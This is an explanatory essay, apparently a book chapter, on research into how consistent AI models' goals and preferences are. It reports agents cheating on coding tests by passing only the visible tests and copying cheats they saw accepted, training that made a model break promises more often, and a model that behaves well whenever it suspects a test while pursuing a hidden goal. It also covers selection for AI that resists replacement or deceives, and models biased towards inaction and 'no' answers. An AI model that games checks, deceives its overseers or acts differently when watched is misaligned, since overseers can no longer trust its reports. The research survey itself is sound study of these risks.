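One explanation is that the agents took acceptance as permission. With no example in front of them, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a single sentence told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68 per cent is still high, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. The record also gave the agents working code for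 a test they could not pass honestly, and some may simply have used it.

The habit persisted mainly within a single conversation. There, 70 per cent of agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

The same models usually followed the rule when alone, so their behaviour looks more like a disposition that certain surroundings bring out, as shard theory describes, than a fixed goal of passing tests. But a reward-seeker might behave the same way if the record changed its estimate of what the grader would accept.

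The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. Vaid also cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

### Motives from human text

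Vaid compares these agents with people, who break rules more readily after seeing others break them with approval. The resemblance may arise because developers train language models to predict what people write. A network that predicts a quarrel well has to represent, in some form, what each side wants. This doesn't give the network an appetite or a rival, but it can reproduce the patterns of choice that hunger and rivalry cause in people.

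Biases that nobody asked a model to show are better evidence of this than anything it writes about its feelings. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky swapped the post-training data of different models and measured more than 30 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only post-training data, so the biases seem to come mainly from pretraining.

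Post-training can add other biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most models were also biased towards answering "no", which people were not. A model might therefore advise against doing something when asked whether to do it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. The researchers compared versions with and without post-training and traced these biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

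Both findings count against the simple form of step 2. Language models have no evolutionary history, yet they have acquired some human inconsistencies from their data and at least one new inconsistency from their training. A model trained on games it plays against itself would not acquire inconsistencies from human data, but its training could still introduce new ones.

### A character chosen on purpose

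Some developers don't try to keep human-like motives out of their models. In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a set of principles drawn partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* explains that Anthropic sampled principles from this constitution while generating training data, and that the document did not state how the finished model would behave. For Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic added "character training", in which researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

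In the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic explicitly defends its choice of a human-like character. It considers the alternative of training an AI to care only about conforming to outside instructions. Such an AI would refuse to help build a weapon because a document forbade it, not because it cared about the victims. Anthropic argues against this approach because an AI that stopped conforming would have no other ethical grounding, and because training for obedience and indifference might generalise badly. It also points out that people have long experience of human-like minds and almost none of alien ones, so it is wary of moving further from the familiar kind than it must. These reasons do not settle whether human-like motives are in fact safer.

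The document therefore aims for a middle course, in which Claude has its own values but gives special priority to safety and human oversight. Claude is meant to weigh most considerations together, with no fixed rate for trading one against another, but a few absolute prohibitions rule out certain actions altogether. These prohibitions need not violate the continuity axiom, as an infinite aversion to some outcome would, because an agent can follow them without ranking every gamble by its chance of catastrophe.

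This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's early design, which derived every smaller aim from one benevolent goal. Part of step 2 still holds, because people chose these motives deliberately and wrote them in a document they can revise, whereas no animal got its drives that way. But the document cannot guarantee that training produces the character it describes. A model that aimed to be honest would give the same answers as one that aimed only to satisfy graders who reward honesty, as long as those graders could reliably tell which answers were honest.

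### Selection among AI systems

Even if developers could choose a machine's motives exactly, competition might change which motives survive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, some way for traits to persist from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers make many versions and build new ones by copying and adjusting old ones, and the versions that customers and governments adopt spread at the expense of the rest.

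Hendrycks expected companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI because those that held back would fall behind. This competition could spread systems that gain resources, resist replacement or deceive when it benefits them, even if nobody wanted such systems to spread. He called these traits selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they promote their own spread, whether or not any selfish feeling is involved. If Hendrycks is right, selection among finished machines could reintroduce the selfishness that Yudkowsky thought a designer could leave out.

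The argument depends on who does the selecting. Dogs have been intensely selected for thousands of years, and most are friendlier than wolves because people chose which ones to breed. Buyers who could tell an honest system from a deceptive one would push AI in the same direction. Hendrycks's worry applies most strongly where buyers can't tell the difference or competition leaves them no time to check. Traits might also spread without breeding. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, although nobody copied or retrained any model.

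Competition might restore inconsistency as well as selfishness. *Alignment by Socialization (2026)* applies an evolutionary model to a *lineage* of AI agents, which may be the running copies of one model or its successive versions. All the copies in a generation face the same situation and must choose between two objectives without knowing which will be rewarded. As with the birds that nested in the valley or on the hill, a lineage that always chooses the objective more likely to be rewarded can die out in a single generation when the other one is rewarded, so selection may favour a lineage whose copies vary their choices. No single copy would then have a stable preference between the two objectives. The pressure is weaker for machines than for birds in one respect, because a company can revive a failed lineage if it has kept the model's weights.

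## How consistent language models' preferences are

Step 5 of the argument holds that capable machines will pursue consistent goals. Researchers can partly test this on current language models by asking them to choose between thousands of pairs of options and checking whether a single ranking fits the answers. An observer could still explain away a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by redescribing the options, but this is less plausible when the tests use fixed sentences. Few people would say that a kayak becomes a different prize when it is mentioned second instead of first.

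### Choices between states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models answered only "A" or "B" to show which outcome they would prefer. The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each one.

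They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one answer to the next around a fixed average. If outcome *x* has average utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), and the variations are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* with probability Φ(0.6), or 73 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, this falls to 62 per cent. The formula therefore allows for inconsistent answers, but treats them as noise around one ranking.

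The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how often a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, but the rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Greater decisiveness cannot by itself explain the drop, because firm preferences assigned at random would form cycles just as often.

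Larger models also followed expected utility theory more closely when the options included gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Some questions let the models answer in their own words, such as which one painting they would save from a museum fire. On these questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

This is the best evidence for step 5 from current models, but it is weaker on completeness. Mazeika and colleagues took the larger models' decisiveness as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete. But forced answers can hide preferential gaps, and they did not test for these by slightly improving one option. Averaging answers over both orders of the options can also mislead, because a model that always picks the first option scores each at 50 per cent and looks indifferent.

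The experiment also gives reason to doubt that the models' preferences are consistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 immediately or a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve but fitted an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse as a date approaches. The researchers did not test for such reversals, and they excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve from the main analysis. Even so, as models get larger, they seem to become more consistent at a single moment while discounting more like humans.

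### Cycles that noise does not explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption that a model has only one ranking. In four tasks with 50 items each, seven open-weight models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

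Their test relies on a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model picks *i* over *j* at least half the time, and *j* over *k* at least half the time, then

P(*i* over *k*) ≥ the larger of P(*i* over *j*) and P(*j* over *k*).

The condition holds if each item has a fixed score, the noise is the same for every item, and a larger gap between two scores makes the higher-scoring item more likely to win. The gap between *i* and *k* is the gap between *i* and *j* plus the gap between *j* and *k*, so it is at least as large as either.

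OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B broke the condition in the car dilemmas. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers measure such a violation by how far the last preference falls short of what the condition requires. For example, if the model picked the athlete over the executive 70 per cent of the time and the executive over the woman 60 per cent, it would have to pick the athlete over the woman at least 70 per cent of the time. If it did so only 30 per cent of the time, the shortfall would be 40 percentage points.

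Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfall over all sets of three items and compared it with simulated answers from a single noisy ranking. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. This remained true when they analysed one wording and one order at a time, so changes of wording or order cannot fully explain the difference. The typical excess was often small, however, ranging from 0.02 to about 9 percentage points depending on the model and the task.

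A mixture of rankings can produce such a pattern. Suppose that each time GPT-OSS answers, it draws one of these rankings of whom to sacrifice first:

- athlete, executive, woman (30 per cent of the time)
- woman, athlete, executive (40 per cent)
- executive, woman, athlete (30 per cent)

In the example above, the athlete comes before the executive 70 per cent of the time, the executive before the woman 60 per cent, and the athlete before the woman 30 per cent. Each ranking is consistent, but the rankings together produce a cycle, as the votes of the three company directors did.

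Chawla and colleagues fitted a model that allowed up to five rankings and some purely random answers. In most cases, it predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. They also estimated an effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to those a language model rarely uses. The mixture above would count as 2.97 rankings, while two rankings used 90 and 10 per cent of the time would count as 1.4.

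| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

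\* The fitting procedure did not settle properly, so the estimate is less reliable.

The highest figures are close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method became less accurate when there really were five rankings, so it is safer to read 4.89 as "several". The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. Gemma 4 31B seemed to have just one ranking in the car dilemmas, yet its excess shortfall there was typically about 3 percentage points.

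A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver 41st among the 50 cities, but two other rankings, which together accounted for 41 per cent of its answers, put it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. The rankings seem to reflect confusion about Denver's size, which could also affect an agent with perfectly consistent goals.

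These results conflict with Mazeika's less than they seem to. Chawla's test assumes equal noise for every item, whereas the Thurstonian model lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 3, 2 and 0, with variances of 8, 1 and 1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

- first over second: Φ(1/3), or 63 per cent
- second over third: Φ(2/√2), or 92 per cent
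- first over third: Φ(3/3), or 84 per cent.

The last figure is 8 points too low for strong stochastic transitivity, even though there is only one ranking. Unequal noise might therefore explain some of the smaller shortfalls. But it cannot explain a full cycle like the one with the athlete, because in the Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher average utility is always more likely to be chosen.

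### Rankings of moral values

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for consistent rankings of moral wrongs by asking five models which of two short stories described the worse act. The stories covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which can be paired in 21 ways. Each model judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, making 12 sets of choices. The researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the start of its answer, rather than collecting repeated answers.

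In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the seven wrongs matched the model's more probable answer to every question. A single cycle among the 35 possible groups of three is enough to fail this test, and a model that answered at random would pass only about once in 416 sets. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to give at least 90 per cent probability to the answer that fitted the ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the easier test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6.

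The rankings were less stable than these figures suggest. Swapping the two stories in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of presentation, and it isn't clear whether the effect is larger in models. But an agent whose ranking changes this much with the order of two stories does not have a settled ranking to pursue.

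Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Researchers who average over wordings or orders before testing for consistency may therefore find a ranking that the model never used.

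Wasson and colleagues also tested whether each set of answers fitted a mixture of rankings, and only 13 of the 60 did. Gemini's answers fitted one when averaged, but none of its 12 individual sets did. Chawla and colleagues may therefore have found too many rankings, because they fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders. Pooling could make a model with a single ranking for each wording appear to have several. But the mixture test is strict in one respect. If a model always picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, every ranking in the mixture must put *x* above *z*, so a model that picked *x* over *z* only half the time would fail. It would still pass the easier test for a single ranking.

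### Investments, decoys and special treats

Models look more consistent when the options differ in only two numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. When a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. Four models scored 100 per cent on this test, and the lowest score was 86 per cent, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Choosing by coin toss would score 50 per cent.

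A simple utility function described these choices fairly well:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Every model disliked risk, but to different degrees. Take one investment with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. With the estimate of β for Qwen 3 8B (0.0031), the riskier one is worth 6.9 and the safer one 4.6. With the estimate for Ministral 3 8B (0.0114), the riskier one is worth −1.4 and the safer one 3.6. Two consistent models could therefore give a saver opposite advice.

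The same models often failed when Buchanan and Foster changed something irrelevant. When options A and B were the same investment, an unbiased model should have chosen each label half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B almost always chose the same label. This bias is harmless when the investments are identical, but it could decide the choice when they are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster removed it by averaging over both orders before they looked for cycles. The models' high scores are therefore based on averaged answers, and a customer who asks only once doesn't get that correction.

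Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others should not have changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but it did. On a scale where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 1.2. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, a factor of about 15. Even a shift that large need not reverse a preference, since odds of 100 to 1 would still be about 7 to 1. Decoys have a similar effect on animals, though hunger cannot explain the effect in language models.

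Wording can have large effects too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models would choose a premium product over an ordinary one. It reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the wording suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, which could be reasonable because a treat serves a different purpose. The 36 per cent rise when the money came from a gift card instead of a bank account is harder to defend, since the money buys the same things.

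Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve, found that most models divided money equally in simple games and disliked inequality more than people did in similar experiments. But masking the social context of the game changed their choices. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models also gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering one-off questions than when playing strategic games.

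A single network can also play several characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* notes that these characters may have radically different preferences, and identifies a pattern of activity inside the network that tracks those preferences. This pattern is closer to the internal component Ngo wanted than a utility function fitted from outside is. But it doesn't show that the network has one set of goals, because the preferences it tracks change with the character, and a consistent character might last only as long as the prompt that produced it.

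### Whether a preference motivates

An agent can rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models' preferences affect how hard they work. They first measured seven models' preferences among policies and among ways of saving lives, such as rescuing people of one nationality or another. Thurstonian models fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average.

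They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another. A panel of three language models judged which piece of work was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

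| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the work with the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An instruction to try hard | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote better essays when told to, and the judges could tell the difference, but offering the models an outcome they preferred did not improve their work. They did no better when promised that 1,000 human lives would be saved than in a competition with nothing at stake. Offering outcomes that were further apart in the ranking made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote.

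Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent rankings should not count as evidence of desires that motivate behaviour. Their result supports this for the tasks they tested, but it does not show that the rankings are meaningless. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. A model trained to do every task well might similarly do equally good work whatever the sponsor promises. The models' work did get worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences altogether. The researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose, so the drop in quality may be a weak form of refusal.

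The models may also not have believed the promise. In *do llms have desires*, an online discussion of the result, one participant said it is hard to tell a model that human lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. Someone replied that making the stakes more vivid risks revealing what the experimenters want to see, which models readily pick up on.

Preferences do seem to affect behaviour when the task is to choose between the outcomes themselves. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, even though the models were not told to act on those preferences. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent, which agrees with Zhou and Ackerman. A model that recommends a charity expresses much the same ranking as it does when answering a question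 about charities, but to write a better essay to help that charity, it would have to treat the essay as a means to an end.

There is some evidence that language models' preferences affect what they do. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models kept working depended on who would receive it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes strong and stable preferences about how models spend their time. For example, they avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Developers do not seem to have trained many of these preferences on purpose, and saving computation does not explain the dislike of tedium. Preferences about activities may therefore guide behaviour more reliably than preferences about distant states of the world.

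The difference matters because step 5 is about goals that machines pursue. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged, but there would be no reason to expect the same of a model that ranked 500 outcomes without cycles and did nothing to bring about the ones it ranked higher.

### Size, reasoning and the newest models

Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency increased with size and capability, but other results are mixed. Gemma 4 31B had fewer effective rankings than the smaller Gemma 3 12B in the car dilemmas but more for jokes. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 70B had slightly fewer cycles than the 8B version, but it was more biased towards one label and more affected by the decoy. This may be partly because larger models tend to be more decisive. If a model gives one option odds of 1,000 to 1, a modest change in its internal scores can greatly alter those odds without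 changing which option it prefers.

Whether a model reasons before answering may matter as much as its size. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that those that reasoned first met these conditions more often. Buchanan and Foster tested models without reasoning, as did Wasson and colleagues, so both studies may have underestimated how consistent the same models can be. But reasoning also made models more responsive to emotional prompts. When Tak and colleagues asked a reasoning model to imagine mild fear, it never chose to gamble.

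Researchers have tested the most capable models least. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest models because of their cost. Wasson and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Claude models because Anthropic does not release the probabilities they needed. Their method also cannot measure choices that models make after reasoning. Buchanan and Foster tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only on choices between investments and without reasoning. The main evidence that consistency keeps increasing with capability therefore still comes from Mazeika's comparison of models available by early 2025, most of which answered without reasoning first.

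## Whether more capable systems fail more consistently

Step 5 of the argument is that capable machines pursue consistent goals. If so, a capable machine with the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time, while one without consistent goals would fail differently from one attempt to the next. Researchers can therefore test step 5 by checking how consistently AI systems fail.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

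In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published a survey, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He recruited 14 people he knew who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them wrote lists totalling 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of the list writers, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis.

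The more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. This was true among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. At the same level of judged intelligence, the models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that getting smarter tends to make an agent more of a "hot mess", which fits Stanovich's view that simpler minds find consistency easier.

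The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, probably because the question about coherence had three parts. Raters had to judge how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. The earlier comparison of a thermostat with a company showed that these are different senses of coherence. A university that teaches, does research and runs a hospital has no single simple goal, but its departments may rarely get in one another's way. Raters would rank it low if they focused on the first part of the question, but might rank it high if they focused on the last.

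Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested several ways it could mislead. People may judge clever creatures incoherent because they don't understand the creatures' plans. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones, even though we can explain less of what they do. A less coherent entity may also be more effective, since what an entity achieves depends roughly on its capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent scores 30.

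### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein's survey recorded opinions, but he later helped to measure behaviour directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked language models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from their own average. The researchers then defined

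error-incoherence = variance / error.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

The measure is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where a model's code either passes or fails each test. Suppose the code passes a particular test in a fraction *p* of attempts, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The correct score is 1, so bias² is (1 − *p*)² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, which gives

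error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

For a single test that the model sometimes fails, error-incoherence is the pass rate. For several equally weighted tests, it is the chance that the model would pass if it retried a randomly chosen failure.

A better model can easily score as more incoherent. In this example, two models each attempt ten tests many times.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
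|---|---|---|
| Tests it always passes | 4 | 8 |
| Tests it passes half the time | 2 | 2 |
| Tests it always fails | 4 | 0 |
| Bias² | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 50% |

The stronger model is no more erratic than the weaker one and makes a fifth as many errors. Its error-incoherence is five times as high because it passes the four tests that the weaker model always failed.

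### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also varied the worked examples in the prompts for the science and general knowledge questions.

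Across all these kinds of task, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The result could have gone the other way, because a model that always fails a hard test makes many mistakes with no variance. One participant in an online discussion nevertheless thought the result was obvious, on the grounds that models make more mistakes on harder tasks.

Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's answers at its median reasoning length for that question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, and a difference in accuracy can't explain this because the two groups were about equally accurate. It is unclear whether long reasoning causes erratic answers or whether reasoning that is already muddled tends to run longer.

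Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. When the researchers averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the stronger model in the table averaged ten attempts, its variance would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 and its error-incoherence from 50 to about 9 per cent. However, an agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

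The results for model size were mixed. The researchers sorted the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models in the family got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

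### A network that imitates an optimiser

The researchers also built an artificial case in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by moving downhill in steps of fixed length. The bowl curves fifty times as sharply in one direction as in another, so the route to the bottom is awkward to follow. They then trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step from its current position.

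After training, each network had to descend on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. A small error at one step changed the position from which the network made its next prediction, so errors could build up. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

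This matters for step 5 because it suggests that a machine might aim at the right thing before it becomes good at reaching it. But the networks only copied another program's steps and received no reward for reaching the bottom. Each network also always took the step it considered most likely, so it would have followed the same path every time from a given starting point. The variance here came from differences between starting points, whereas in the tests of language models it came from repeated attempts at the same question.

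### What the critics objected to

Soon after the study appeared, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that the share of error due to variance does not measure how much error there is. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost always right and could be extremely effective at whatever it does, even though more than 99.9 per cent of its error comes from variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

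The critique also distinguishes being unable to do something from being disposed to do something else. The smallest networks in the optimiser experiment had high bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different goal. The same is true of many failures by language models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its error was 1/2 and its variance 1/12, so its error-incoherence was about 17 per cent. Most of its error would count as bias, even though GPT-5 may have been trying to solve every task.

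The critique argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of general knowledge questions. The critique also objected to the claim that systems which optimise a fixed objective are vanishingly rare among all possible systems of this kind. Systems that write grammatical English are equally rare, but developers still train models to write it.

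One of the researchers replied that calling the measure "incoherence" had caused much of the confusion. He suggested that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, because the measure does not capture how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. He also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for very capable AI.

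Hägele and colleagues then revised the paper and its blog post to use the term "error-incoherence". In the original post, under the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", they had written that larger models did not reliably become more coherent on hard problems. In the revised version, they make this claim only about errors, and describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They added that their method needs a known correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

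In a further reply, they disputed some of the criticisms, arguing that the nearly perfect model with high variance would still be less worrying than one with high bias, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change between attempts. Developers are also working to reduce the total number of errors, but this does not determine whether the remaining errors will be consistent. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would show up as biased, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

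That last reply holds only if the tests include situations in which the model would act on its secret goal. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested could make few errors on the tests, most of them random, and still pursue a very consistent goal elsewhere. One objection in the critique was that the study more or less assumed such models don't exist.

The researchers also expected one kind of error to become more consistent. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may learn to do it every time. The earlier experiment with o3 fits this prediction. When the model believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, further training raised the rate of broken promises from 40 to 87 per cent. If we treat keeping the promise as a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence fell from 60 to 13 per cent, which means the dishonesty also became more consistent.

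### What success on long tasks measures

Some critics found it odd to suggest that AI was becoming less coherent while developers were competing to build agents that could complete longer tasks. METR measures this ability by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

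This great improvement in skill requires errors to become much rarer or easier to correct. Suppose a task consists of equal steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time on 100 steps, an agent needs an error rate of no more than about 0.7 per cent per step, and on 1,000 steps, no more than about 0.07 per cent. Real tasks are less uniform. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

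METR explains that a time horizon indicates how difficult a task is. It does not measure how long an agent can keep pursuing a goal, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come with clear instructions and criteria for success, and models do worse when they have to exercise more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. This too is mainly evidence about skill, because a researcher can pursue the right goal throughout and still design useless experiments.

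A time horizon also doesn't measure whether failures are consistent. One agent might always solve the same half of a set of tasks, while another solves every task half the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by comparing an agent's average success rate with the share of tasks it solves on every attempt. Both agents average 50 per cent, but the first solves 50 per cent of the tasks on all five of five attempts, and the second only about 3 per cent.

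*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistent paths. This matters for inferring goals, because an agent that reaches the same result by different routes, particularly when its usual route is blocked, gives better evidence of a goal than one that repeats a single routine.

### Running a business for a year

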